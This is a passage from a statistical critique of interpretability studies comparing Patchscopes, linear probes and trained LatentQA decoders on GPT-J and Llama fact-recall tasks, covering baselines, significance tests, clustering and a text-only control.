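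The recommended procedure relies on the same bound. After a small pilot study, a researcher sets the margin to half the difference between the two classifiers' scores and solves for $n$. In simulations on the paper's case studies, datasets of the recommended size were large enough to detect the difference more than 80% of the time, so the procedure may still serve as a rule of thumb. The paper's experiments used at least 128 training examples per class, roughly 30 times as many as the currency probe had. The framework also assumes a fixed set of classes, so it doesn't cover answers that are missing from training.

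### What guessing would score

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without the score for always giving the most common answer. Hernandez and colleagues plotted a random-guess baseline for every relation, but Ghandeharioun and colleagues' table has no baseline for guessing. With an estimated 17 countries and 14 currencies, the most common currency could belong to as many as four countries. Answering "euro" every time might then score about 24%, more than the probe's 17.7%. If no currency had more than two countries, the same strategy would score at most 12%. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures whether the probe did better or worse than a constant answer.

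Cross-validation on tasks with very few examples can also push a probe's score below chance. If a currency happens to be overrepresented in the training folds, it is underrepresented in the test fold, so a probe that has learned only which answers are common will lean towards the wrong ones.

The standard deviation of the probe's accuracy across layers is 2.2 points for currencies, 2.6 for chief executives and 3.2 for tools, but 9 to 11 points for object superclass, sports and playing positions. A probe that reads something from the vectors should improve as the model's layers add facts about the subject. Accuracy that stays low and flat from the first layer to the last is more likely if the folds or the most common answer determine it. This is weak evidence, because low scores have less room to vary.

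### Any target layer, any of 20 tokens

For each saved vector, the Patchscope makes 28 attempts of up to 20 tokens each, so the object could appear in up to 560 tokens of generated text. The probe returns only one class.

If each run had a 5% chance of producing the right word and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1-(1-0.05)^{28} \approx 0.76.$$

A method that is wrong 95% of the time at any given target layer would score 76%. The runs are far from independent, of course. They share the saved vector, the target prompt and the model's weights, and patching at layer 6 instead of layer 5 changes only one layer's worth of computation. Neighbouring layers will often generate the same text, and then a second failure is nearly certain after the first. At the extreme, 28 identical runs are worth exactly one. The right figure lies somewhere between, depending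 on how many independent tries the 28 amount to:

| Chance of success per run | 1 try | 4 independent tries | 28 independent tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 25% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 95% |

Lucky guesses raise accuracy most on tasks with few possible answers. A run that names one of the three phases of matter at random is right a third of the time, and at least one of four such independent runs is right 80% of the time. The Patchscope's 91.9% on substance phase, which hardly changes with the source layer, is therefore less impressive than it looks. Luck can't contribute much for chief executives, because a wrong vector is unlikely to lead the model to "Satya Nadella" in any of 28 attempts. The 47.8% accuracy there probably comes mostly from cases where the vector does lead the decoder to the right person.

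Ghandeharioun and colleagues could measure the inflation from their heatmaps of source and target layers. For a given source layer, the any-layer score is at least the rate at the best single target layer, and the difference is the gain from choosing a layer for each fact. Some of that gain might be real. Perhaps one country's vector works best at layer 3 and another's at layer 8, in which case a fixed layer would understate what the method can extract.

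Counting any success makes sense as a test of whether some patch can recover the fact, which is close to how Ghandeharioun and colleagues frame the method. It is a weaker measure of how well the Patchscope would work for someone who doesn't already know the answer. That person has 28 continuations, perhaps naming several currencies, and needs a rule for picking one. The probe already has such a rule. To give the probe comparable freedom, one could count it as right whenever the correct class is among its top few, although with 14 classes a random top five would score 36%.

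Searching the text for the object also produces false matches and misses real ones. A simple string search finds "gas" in "gasoline" and misses "greenback" as a name for the dollar.

### Only facts that GPT-J can state

The filter on facts is similar to the Patchscope's test, which uses the same kind of prompt and the same 20-token criterion but replaces the subject's name with a vector. The filter therefore keeps only facts that this kind of prompt can retrieve when it names the subject. This puts the Patchscope's ceiling close to 100%, because it should succeed whenever the vector identifies the subject and the decoder can use that vector.

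The filter affects the probe mainly by removing training data. In Hernandez and colleagues' counts, which differ somewhat because they come from prompts with eight worked examples, the filter cuts chief executives from 298 to about 90, tools from 52 to 31, currencies from 30 to 19 and capitals from 24 to 16. The filter also excludes any facts that a probe could read from the vector but GPT-J fails to output, which would count in the probe's favor if they exist.

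The filter is still reasonable, because neither method should be penalized for failing to find a fact that GPT-J never learned. But it would be better to filter only the test facts and also train the probe on the facts that the filter excludes. The vectors won't encode some of those labels, but the extra examples might help the probe more than the noise hurts it.

### Open answers and the cost of labels

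The scoring puts the Patchscope at a disadvantage in one respect. The probe chooses from 14 currencies, so it always names a currency, and a random choice is right 7% of the time. The Patchscope chooses from GPT-J's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens at every step. It can continue "The official currency of x" with a remark about the exchange rate and never name a currency, even if the vector contains the necessary information. A correct answer is therefore stronger evidence when it comes from an open vocabulary than from a short list. The 28 attempts compensate for this disadvantage to some extent, but the size of each effect is unknown, so they may not cancel out.

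Training-free decoding also has the advantage of not needing labels. A probe for chief executives would need several companies for each name, and most names don't have that many.

Training-free decoding needs no labels, but this is no advantage in an evaluation, because scoring the Patchscope requires the same answer key that would train a probe. For a yes-or-no property, the results with ten or fewer positive examples suggest that a probe can need very few labels. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) tests whether relations are linear using only the model's own next-token predictions, with no prepared triples. A probe trained this way learns to predict the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Llama 3.1, for instance, is poor at recognising subjective statements, but a linear method can approximately recover its wrong answers from the middle layers. The model's own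 answers may be the better target for studying what it believes. The drawback is that the most likely next token is sometimes nonsense. The advantage of training-free decoding is therefore greatest for relations with very many possible answers and for questions that a researcher thinks of on the spot.

### A fair protocol

A better comparison would split the data into training, validation and test sets by subject rather than by passage, so that all passages about France go into the same set. Every object in the test set should also occur with several subjects in training. Where that is impossible, as with capitals, an ordinary probe should be treated as inapplicable to the task, and its score of zero should be left out of any average.

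Both methods would then choose from the same list. For the Patchscope, this means computing the probability that the decoder gives to each candidate after the patched prompt, and taking the highest:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o\in\Omega} P_{M^*}\big(o \mid T,\; \bar h_{i^*}^{\ell^*} \leftarrow h\big).$$

Names with more tokens tend to have lower probabilities, so scoring has to account for length. Hernandez and colleagues avoid the problem by checking only the first token, but this confuses names that start with the same token. A model may also favour "dollar" whichever vector is patched in, and subtracting each candidate's score under the unpatched "x" would partly correct for this. The open-ended score is still worth reporting alongside this candidate-based score, because open answers are a large part of the method's appeal.

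Each method should get one configuration, chosen on the validation subjects and then fixed: a source layer and $\lambda$ for the probe, and a source layer, target layer and prompt wording for the Patchscope. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) split 36,308 examples into 70% for training and 15% each for validation and testing, but chose the layer to report by how well its vectors clustered by emotion, and acknowledges that this choice was not fully separate from the held-out data. With 17 countries, each one changes the score by about six percentage points, so the best of 28 layers will look good partly by chance. Tuning on validation labels is also a form of supervision, so if a Patchscope is tuned on 50 known facts, the probe should have the same 50. To get a label-free score, one could instead fix the layers in advance, for example by using the same source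 and target layer, as Hussein and colleagues suggest.

The most informative addition would be a curve of the probe's accuracy against the number of labelled subjects, with the Patchscope's accuracy as a horizontal line. The point where they cross would show how many labelled subjects the probe needs to match the Patchscope. If the curve is still rising at the largest training set, the probe falls short at least partly because it has too little data. If it levels off well below the line, even with every answer available in training, that supports Ghandeharioun and colleagues' explanation that the relation is too complex for a linear classifier. Currencies and tools have too few examples for such a curve. GPT-J matches about 244 athletes to the correct sport, which would allow a curve from 20 to perhaps 160 training subjects. The continents of landmarks would be better still, with nearly 800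 correct facts and only a handful of possible answers.

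## Statistical tests over layers, facts and tasks

Ghandeharioun and colleagues report six significant wins for the Patchscope, using t-tests that treat GPT-J's layers as the observations. A significance test estimates how much a result would vary across samples of the same kind, so the choice of observation determines how far the result generalises. The evidence for the Patchscope looks considerably weaker if one treats passages, countries or whole relations as the observations instead.

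### The test over layers

For one task, let $d_\ell$ be the Patchscope's accuracy at source layer $\ell$ minus the probe's accuracy at the same layer. The paired t statistic over $L$ layers is

$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt{L}},$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of the differences and $s_d$ is their standard deviation. A large $t$ means that the average gap is big compared with how much the gap fluctuates from layer to layer. The p-value is the probability of a $t$ at least this far from zero if the true mean difference were zero and the $L$ differences were independent draws from a normal distribution.

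If the methods were equally good and the tests independent, twelve such tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 46% of the time ($1-0.95^{12}$). The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of $0.05/12 \approx 0.004$ for each task. Positive values of $t$ in the table favour the Patchscope. The last column is a recalculation that treats the layers as only four independent observations, for reasons given below.

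| Task | Reported $t$ | Reported $p$ | $p$ with four independent observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food from country | 26.7 | below 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Substance phase | 25.6 | below 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| Country currency | 20.3 | below 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Task done by tool | 18.2 | below 0.00001 | 0.006 |
| Company CEO | 16.7 | below 0.00001 | 0.008 |
| Fruit outside colour | 12.4 | below 0.00001 | 0.02 |
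| Product by company | 1.76 | 0.091 | 0.55 |
| Fruit inside colour | 0.13 | 0.901 | above 0.9 |
| Plays professional sport | −2.02 | 0.054 | 0.50 |
| Plays position in sport | −2.07 | 0.049 | 0.49 |
| Star constellation | −2.98 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| Object superclass | −5.25 | below 0.0001 | 0.14 |

Without the correction, the playing positions task would count as a win for the probe, and the difference on the star constellations task would also count as significant.

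### Two oddities in the reported figures

The paper's description of the test mentions "a 40-layer model", but GPT-J has 28 layers. The p-values show that 40 is a slip. For products, $t = 1.757$ corresponds to $p = 0.087$ with 40 layers, 0.090 with 28 and 0.091 with 27, and the reported value is 0.091. The seven tasks on which the probe scored zero allow a more direct check. There, $s_d$ is simply the standard deviation of the Patchscope's own accuracy, so one can solve for the number of layers:

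$$L = \left(\frac{t\, s_d}{\bar d}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{22.43 \times 14.14}{61.61}\right)^2 \approx 26.5$$

for capitals, and almost exactly the same for the other six. So the tests probably covered 27 of GPT-J's 28 layers. The number 40 may be left over from Vicuna 13B, which does have 40 layers and appears elsewhere in the paper. The difference between 27 and 28 has no practical effect, and the calculations below use 28.

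The second oddity, which is harder to explain, is in the results for star constellations. The Patchscope has the higher mean, 18.35% against 17.54%, but $t$ is −2.98, which would mean that the probe did better. The size of $t$ is also strange. For a gap of 0.81 points to give a $t$ of nearly 3, positive or negative, the two methods' accuracies would need a correlation of about 0.96 across layers. The same calculation gives correlations between roughly −0.8 and 0.8 for the other eleven tasks. At least one of the figures for star constellations is probably wrong.

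The error doesn't change the result under the Bonferroni correction, because $p = 0.006$ just misses the threshold. It would matter under Holm's procedure, a less strict correction that sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/12$, the next with $0.05/11$ and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Dror, Baumer and colleagues (2017), in *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing*, recommend Holm's procedure because it detects more real differences than Bonferroni while still limiting the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tasks depend on each other. The six Patchscope wins and object superclass would pass as before. Star constellations, which come eighth, would also pass, with a threshold of $0.05/5 = 0.01$. The tally would then be either seven to one or six to two, depending on whether one trusts the mean or the sign of $t$.

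Both corrections deal only with the number of tests. If the individual p-values are too small to begin with, neither will fix that.

### Why 28 layers are not 28 observations

They are almost certainly too small. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a country whose currency is easy to read at one layer will usually be easy to read at the next, and the published accuracy curves are correspondingly smooth. Suppose that the differences at neighbouring layers have correlation $\rho$, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further layer. For estimating a mean, $L$ layers are then worth about

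$$L_{\text{eff}} \approx L\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.75$, GPT-J's 28 layers are worth four. The $t$ for the outside colour of fruit falls from 12.4 to $12.4 \times \sqrt{4/28} \approx 4.7$. With only three degrees of freedom left, that gives $p \approx 0.02$, which no longer passes the corrected threshold.

Of the six wins, only national foods and substance phase would still pass. Currencies would narrowly fail, though they would pass under Holm's procedure. The probe's one win, on object superclass, would also fail.

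The value 0.75 is an illustration, since Ghandeharioun and colleagues don't report how strongly neighbouring layers correlate. At $\rho = 0.5$ there would be about nine effective layers, and all six Patchscope wins would be significant, but the probe's still would not. Anyone with the accuracies at each layer could easily estimate the correlation.

There is a worse problem, which a better estimate of $\rho$ would not solve. Every layer's accuracy comes from the same facts. If the sample happens to contain countries that suit the Patchscope, it contains them at all 28 layers, and averaging over layers does nothing to remove that piece of luck. In symbols, the variance of the mean difference is roughly

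$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) \approx \sigma^2_{\text{facts}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{layers}}}{L_{\text{eff}}},$$

and the t-test estimates only the second term. One could save the residual stream twice per layer, once after the attention step and once after the MLP. That would give 56 vectors per name and, if the new accuracies resembled the old ones, raise the $t$ for the outside colour of fruit from 12.4 to 17.6, without a single additional fruit.

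The study also covered essentially all of GPT-J's layers, so there is no wider population of layers to generalise to. The tiny p-values are best read as showing that, on these six tasks, the Patchscope's lead is large compared with its variation across this model's layers. This rules out the possibility that one or two unusual layers produce the average gap, but it is little evidence that the lead would hold for other countries, other relations or another model.

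### Tasks as observations

Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, argues that a claim about two methods in general should rest on a sample of data sets. Repeated runs on one data set help to pin down the score for that data set, but they don't add to the sample size. For the GPT-J study this gives twelve observations, one per relation:

| Task | Patchscope minus probe (points) | Rank by size |
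|---|---|---|
| Fruit inside colour | +0.6 | 1 |
| Star constellation | +0.9 | 2 |
| Plays position in sport | −3.7 | 3 |
| Product by company | +4.3 | 4 |
| Plays professional sport | −7.5 | 5 |
| Object superclass | −10.8 | 6 |
| Substance phase | +18.1 | 7 |
| Country currency | +33.3 | 8 |
| Fruit outside colour | +35.5 | 9 |
| Task done by tool | +38.0 | 10 |
| Company CEO | +42.8 | 11 |
| Food from country | +58.7 | 12 |

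The simplest test is the sign test, which ignores the size of the gaps. If the methods were equally good, each task would be a coin toss. The Patchscope is ahead on 9 of 12, and the probability of a split at least this uneven is

$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{12}{9}+\binom{12}{10}+\binom{12}{11}+\binom{12}{12}}{2^{12}} = 2\times\frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.15.$$

It would take 10 wins to reach the 5% level.

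Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the sizes of the gaps but only through their ranks. One adds up the ranks of the tasks that each method wins and takes the smaller sum. The probe's three wins have ranks 3, 5 and 6, so $W = 14$, against 64 for the Patchscope. Of the $2^{12}$ ways to assign signs to the twelve ranks, 107 give the probe a sum of 14 or less, so the exact two-sided p-value is $2 \times 107/4096 \approx 0.052$. The usual normal approximation gives

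$$z = \frac{14-39}{\sqrt{162.5}} \approx -1.961,$$

which is just past the critical value of −1.96. The result therefore counts as significant under the approximation and not under the exact test. Obviously nothing should hang on that difference. If the negative $t$ for star constellations is right and the mean is wrong, $W$ rises to 16 and the exact p-value to 0.08.

A paired t-test on the same twelve differences gives $t = 2.6$ and $p \approx 0.02$, with a 95% interval for the average lead of about 3 to 32 points. Demšar warns against using this test on small collections of data sets. The test assumes that the differences are normally distributed, which twelve values are too few to check, and it counts a ten-point difference the same on every task.

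The three p-values, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02, fall as the tests give more weight to the largest gaps. Tools, chief executives, currencies and national foods account for much of that weight, and answers missing from the training folds probably explain part of the gap on at least some of these tasks. The Patchscope leads on five of the other eight tasks, and the Wilcoxon test on those eight gives $p = 0.64$. Dropping tasks after seeing the results isn't a legitimate test, but it does show that the evidence for a general advantage comes mainly from the four dropped tasks.

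Counting only the significant wins, six against one, gives $p = 0.125$ in a sign test on seven tasks. Demšar objects to this kind of counting because if one method were slightly ahead on each of a thousand data sets, the overall pattern would be overwhelming, even if no individual difference were significant. By that argument, the Patchscope's lead of 4.3 points on products should count in its favor, although the paper's summary treats it as a draw.

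Dror and colleagues describe the opposite danger, that a count of significant results can be too high. They simulated 100 data sets with no real difference between two methods. In 96% of runs, at least one data set was significant at the 5% level. Their alternative is a lower bound on the number of data sets with a real difference. With the one-sided p-values sorted from smallest to largest, it is the largest $u$ for which

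$$(N-u'+1)\,p_{(u')} \le 0.05 \quad \text{for every } u' \le u.$$

They used it to compare two sentiment classifiers across twelve pairs of product categories. Ten results were significant, and the bound was six. For GPT-J the bound is also six, or seven if star constellations are counted in the Patchscope's favor, so the paper's count of six still stands after accounting for multiple testing. However, the bound is computed from the p-values over layers, which ignore variation between facts.

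The task-level tests have their own weakness, because the twelve relations are not independent random draws. They all come from one filtered dataset, and some overlap in content. The two fruit tasks probably share many fruits, and the two sports tasks may share athletes. The number of independent observations is therefore, if anything, less than twelve.

### Adding the seven zero-score tasks

With the seven tasks from the appendix, the Patchscope would lead on 16 of 19, and the sign test would give $p = 0.004$. The Wilcoxon p-value would fall by a larger factor, from 0.052 to 0.0004. All seven new gaps exceed 10.8 points, so the ranks of the probe's three wins stay the same and $W$ is still 14, but the number of possible sign assignments rises to $2^{19}$.

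This is not stronger evidence, because both tests assume that each task could have favored either method if the methods were equally good. On capitals and largest cities, the probe was bound to score zero. Adding more relations in which every subject has its own answer would make the p-value arbitrarily small. The test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the two methods are equally accurate on such relations, but that difference was already known, and confirming it provides no information about GPT-J's vectors.

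### Facts as observations

For a single relation, the natural population is further facts of the same kind. McNemar's test compares two methods on individual facts. It sets aside the facts that both methods get right and those that both get wrong. Let $b$ be the number that only the Patchscope gets right, and $c$ the number that only the probe gets right. If the methods are equally accurate, each of these $b+c$ facts is equally likely to fall on either side, so the exact p-value for $b > c$ is

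$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{k}\,2^{-(b+c)}.$$

The currency task has an estimated 17 countries, so the average scores of 51.0% and 17.7% correspond to about nine countries for the Patchscope and three for the probe. If the probe's three are all among the Patchscope's nine, then $b = 6$, $c = 0$ and $p = 0.03$. If there is no overlap, then $b = 9$, $c = 3$ and $p = 0.15$. Both p-values are well above the corrected threshold of 0.004. To pass it with $c = 0$, the Patchscope would need to be right on at least nine countries where the probe is wrong. So a gap with a $t$ of 20 over layers is weak evidence when the test is over countries, because there are so few of them. The same must be true of the other small tasks.

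Dror and colleagues recommend McNemar's test when both methods give right-or-wrong answers on the same examples. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) used it with a Bonferroni correction on six of the same relations. The test needs one outcome per fact. Counting a country's five passages as separate facts would make $b$ and $c$ about five times too large. A researcher could use one passage per country, or take the majority outcome across the five.

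### Allowing for several passages per subject

A method that keeps all the passages has to treat them as clusters. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, regards the questions in an evaluation as a sample from a much larger population and gives a standard error for clustered questions. Let $d_{i,c}$ be the difference between the two methods' scores on passage $i$ about country $c$, and $n$ the total number of passages. Then

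$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c\Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c}-\bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

The inner sum runs over the five passages about one country. If they all succeed or fail together, their deviations add up, and the five passages count as one observation. If their outcomes are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel.

On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. For a currency score of 51% at a single layer, the standard error is 5.5 points if the 83 prompts are independent and 12 points if only the 17 countries are, which gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 75%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) attributes to Messing a separate 2026 finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

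After the first few passages per country in the GPT-J study, reducing the variance much further requires more countries, not more passages. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), Miller splits the variance of a score into data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from random variation in the answers to each question. The random choice of passages in the GPT-J study acts much like prediction noise. In an example of Miller's where question difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging $K$ attempts per question multiplies the variance by $(1+2/K)/3$. Five attempts reduce it to 47% of its original value and fifty to 35%, while the limit is 33%.

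Both papers also recommend paired comparisons, because the same questions are often hard for both methods and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* finds that, in controlled experiments, pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than unpaired comparisons can. The benefit is likely to be smaller here, because the Patchscope may not fail on the same questions as the probe, which fails on answers missing from its training folds.

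### Bootstrapping and retraining

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, but makes an exception for complicated estimators. A score that takes any success among 28 target layers and then averages over 28 source layers probably qualifies. A bootstrap clustered by subject would work as follows for currencies:

1. Draw 17 countries at random from the 17 in the data, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
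2. For each country drawn, include all its passages and both methods' results at every layer.
3. Compute each method's average accuracy and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Dependence between layers does not invalidate the interval, because this procedure resamples each country together with its accuracy at every layer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* similarly resamples each question together with all its paraphrases. With only 17 countries, the interval will still be rough.

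The bootstrap should use the probes' original held-out predictions. If the probes were retrained on each bootstrap sample, a country drawn twice could land in both the training and test folds, and a probe could predict it correctly just by memorising it. However, keeping the predictions fixed means that the interval leaves out the uncertainty about how the probe would have performed with different training countries.

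Measuring that uncertainty means training the probe several times, and the training sets then overlap. Under three-fold cross-validation, any two of them share half their examples, so the three results aren't independent. Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a corrected test for repeated random splits. With $J$ results, and $n_{\text{train}}$ and $n_{\text{test}}$ examples in each split, it replaces the usual variance $s^2/J$ by

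$$s^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right).$$

Repeating the three-fold procedure ten times with new random folds gives 30 results, each with a test set half the size of its training set. The uncorrected factor is $1/30 \approx 0.03$ and the corrected one is 0.53, so the standard error becomes four times as large. More repetitions can't push the corrected factor below 0.5. As with the layers, the extra results all come from the same small set of countries.

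All of these tests need the result for each fact, which the published averages do not contain. With those results, the analysis is fairly easy. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, takes a table with one row per item, accounts for pairing and clustering, and corrects for multiple tests.

### Facts and relations in one model

A hierarchical model can cover facts, relations and layers at once. One version, for method $m$, relation $r$, subject $s$ and source layer $\ell$, is

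$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{correct}) = \mu_m + a_{m,r} + b_{m,s} + g_m(\ell).$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds, $\mu_m$ is the method's general level, $a_{m,r}$ and $b_{m,s}$ are random deviations for each relation and subject, and $g_m$ is a smooth curve over layers. Because the model estimates how much the deviations vary, the uncertainty about the difference between the two values of $\mu_m$ reflects both the small number of relations and the small number of facts in each. The model also pulls the estimate for a relation with 17 countries further towards the average than the estimate for one with hundreds of products, which seems right because the small tasks are so noisy.

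Relations that score zero at every layer, such as capitals and fathers, are better left out of such a model. A score of zero corresponds to log-odds of minus infinity, so their estimates would depend almost entirely on the prior assumptions. With twelve relations, the estimated variation between relations would be very uncertain. Variation between language models would need another term, and estimating it would require results from more models than GPT-J.

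## Repeats on newer models and the text-only control

Two later studies repeated six of the twelve GPT-J tasks on models from 2024. Both also tested a trained decoder, a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about hidden states, and it did far better than the Patchscope. One study also had the same models answer the questions from the text alone, and they did about as well as the trained decoder. A high score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence about what a hidden state contains.

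### How LatentQA trains a decoder

A model isn't trained to handle the vectors that a Patchscope inserts, so *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2026) fine-tuned a copy of the model to do so. The dataset has 16,732 items, of which 8,703 are about information in a text, 4,670 about goals and 3,359 about personas. For example, an item might contain an instruction to behave like a pirate and then a message asking what colour the sky is, paired with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". OpenAI's o1-preview wrote most of this material.

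Training on one item works as follows.

1. Run the target model on the text and save the hidden states at layer 15, for every token and not only the last one.
2. Start the decoder on a row of placeholder tokens followed by the question, and replace the placeholders' vectors at the first layer with the saved ones.
3. Adjust the decoder so that the correct answer becomes more likely.

If $H$ stands for the saved hidden states, $q$ for the question and $a_1,\dots,a_n$ for the tokens of the answer, the loss is

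$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p_\phi(a_t \mid H, q, a_{<t}),$$

where $\phi$ is a fairly small set of weights added to the decoder. The target model and the decoder's original weights stay fixed.

In some items, Pan and colleagues gave the decoder only the hidden states of the message that followed the instruction. Otherwise the decoder could have learned to read the word "pirate" from the instruction's own tokens. With the message alone, it has to use whatever information attention carried over from the instruction.

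They chose the two layers by trying five source layers with five target layers. Patching from layer 15 (of 32) into the first layer gave the lowest test loss, 1.013. With the same source layer, the loss rose steadily as the target layer got deeper, reaching 1.269 at layer 30. Late target layers also did worse on GPT-J, possibly because the placeholder contaminated the result or because too few layers remained after the target. A trained decoder can learn to ignore its placeholders, so having too few remaining layers seems the more likely cause here.

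### A probe from one model and a decoder from another

The six attribute tasks are the factual tasks from the GPT-J comparison, except the one on company chief executives, which Pan and colleagues left out because several answers were out of date. They also left out the commonsense tasks because some passages named several subjects at once ("peaches, plums, and watermelons") and some questions had more than one good answer. These exclusions removed four of the Patchscope's six significant wins on GPT-J and the probe's only significant win.

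The trained decoder received the hidden states of a whole phrase, such as "the World Cup winner Italy", and a question such as "What is the currency of the country?" Its training data contained no questions about these relations.

| Task | Linear probe, GPT-J (%) | Patchscope, Llama 3 (%) | Trained decoder, Llama 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Food from country | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
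| Plays position in sport | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Plays professional sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Product by company | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |
| Average | 38.2 | 32.2 | 70.4 |

The original caption gives Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the model for the whole table, but Pan and colleagues explain in the text that they took the probe's figures from Ghandeharioun and colleagues, who trained their probes on GPT-J. The table therefore does not compare the three methods on one model. It can't support Pan and colleagues' conclusion that a language model reads hidden states better than a linear probe because it is more capable.

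Comparing scores from different models reverses the ranking of the two older methods. On GPT-J, the Patchscope averaged 52.5% on these six tasks and the probe averaged 38.2%. But the probe appears to be ahead by six points when its GPT-J scores are compared with the Patchscope's Llama scores. The study included no probe on Llama.

The probe's figures also average over all of GPT-J's layers, while the other two columns average over Llama's first 15. The probe and the Patchscope each read a single vector, while the trained decoder read one for every token in the phrase. In the original table, the margin after each ± is a 99% confidence interval, except in the probe's row, where it is still the standard deviation across GPT-J's layers. Training six new probes would have been much less work than fine-tuning an eight-billion-parameter decoder.

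The trained decoder's 38-point lead over the Patchscope comes from one model. It is less clear how much of that lead is due to the training, because Pan and colleagues don't report the Patchscope's target layer, which strongly affects its score.

### The same questions from the text alone

Li and colleagues ran the six tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, using each model as both target and decoder. They trained their decoders on the LatentQA data and scored the Patchscope as in the GPT-J study, counting success at any target layer. For the text-only baseline, they gave the unmodified model the source text followed by the question, with no hidden state. Every method could generate up to 20 tokens. The scores for the two methods that read hidden states are averages over source layers 1 to 15.

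| Task | Llama: Patchscope (%) | Llama: trained decoder (%) | Llama: text only (%) | Ministral: Patchscope (%) | Ministral: trained decoder (%) | Ministral: text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country currency | 31 | 79 | 82 | 14 | 77 | 85 |
| Food from country | 21 | 45 | 58 | 1 | 48 | 45 |
| Plays position in sport | 41 | 66 | 59 | 22 | 59 | 57 |
| Plays professional sport | 73 | 84 | 76 | 61 | 78 | 83 |
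| Product by company | 32 | 67 | 67 | 47 | 67 | 68 |
| Star constellation | 28 | 41 | 43 | 15 | 39 | 67 |
| Average | 38 | 64 | 64 | 27 | 61 | 68 |

On average, access to the hidden states gave no advantage over reading the text, but results varied by task. By McNemar's test, the trained decoder was significantly better than the text-only baseline on playing positions with both models and on sports with Llama. It was significantly worse on national foods with Llama, and on sports and constellations with Ministral.

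The text-only scores also help explain why the Patchscope does so much worse here than on GPT-J. In the GPT-J study, a filter removed every fact the model could not state, so the ceiling was close to 100%. Llama answers only 64% of these questions from the text, so the facts evidently did not pass a comparable filter for Llama. Llama's Patchscope average is 59% of its text-only average, similar to the 52.5% on GPT-J, but Ministral's is only 40%. The lower scores therefore don't show that Patchscopes generally work worse on newer models.

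There are two reasons to treat the Patchscope figures as rough. First, when Li and colleagues reran the Llama experiment with the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, the average rose from 38% to 49%. They attribute this to non-determinism and conclude that Patchscopes are often inconsistent. But random variation should raise some scores and lower others, and all six rose, by 6 to 14 points. This looks more like a systematic difference between the runs. The higher average is still well below the text-only baseline of 64%, although on sports the rerun reached 86%, ten points above the baseline.

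The other reason is uncertainty about the source texts. Li and colleagues write that they used only the raw prompts from the dataset, without the extra contexts of the GPT-J study. Yet their example inputs are fragments of running text, such as "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005". They also count 128 currency examples, although the dataset has only 30 countries for that relation. They probably used several passages per country. If so, a significance test that counts each passage separately overstates the evidence.

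### Rebuilding the text from the hidden states

A decoder doesn't see the source text, so the text-only baseline would matter less if hidden states had lost most of the text by layer 15. Li and colleagues tested this by inversion:

1. Train a separate model to reconstruct a text from its hidden states at layer 15, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web texts.
2. Apply it to the hidden states from the six tasks, which it has not seen before, to get a rebuilt text.
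3. Give the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, which has no access to the hidden states.

The reconstruction was nearly perfect when it used the hidden states of all tokens, as the trained decoder does. It scored over 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of overlap between two texts. When it used a single hidden state, as a Patchscope does, the best score was 13, and the rebuilt text usually had the right structure but the wrong names. In one case, Pizza Hut Park became the Emirates Stadium.

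| What Llama 3.1 answers from | Currency (%) | Food (%) | Position (%) | Sport (%) | Product (%) | Constellation (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hidden states, trained decoder | 79 | 45 | 66 | 84 | 67 | 41 | 64 |
| Text rebuilt from all hidden states | 82 | 59 | 58 | 76 | 68 | 42 | 64 |
| One hidden state, Patchscope, any target layer | 31 | 21 | 41 | 73 | 32 | 28 | 38 |
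| One hidden state, Patchscope, layer 15 into the first | 11 | 9 | 8 | 16 | 7 | 6 | 10 |
| Text rebuilt from one hidden state | 44 | 25 | 21 | 49 | 39 | 5 | 31 |

(The last row is for the better of the two inversion models, T5-Base.)

On average, the trained decoder does no better on these tasks than a model that reads a reconstruction of the text. The same holds for Ministral, where the reconstructed text gave 68% and the trained decoder 61%.

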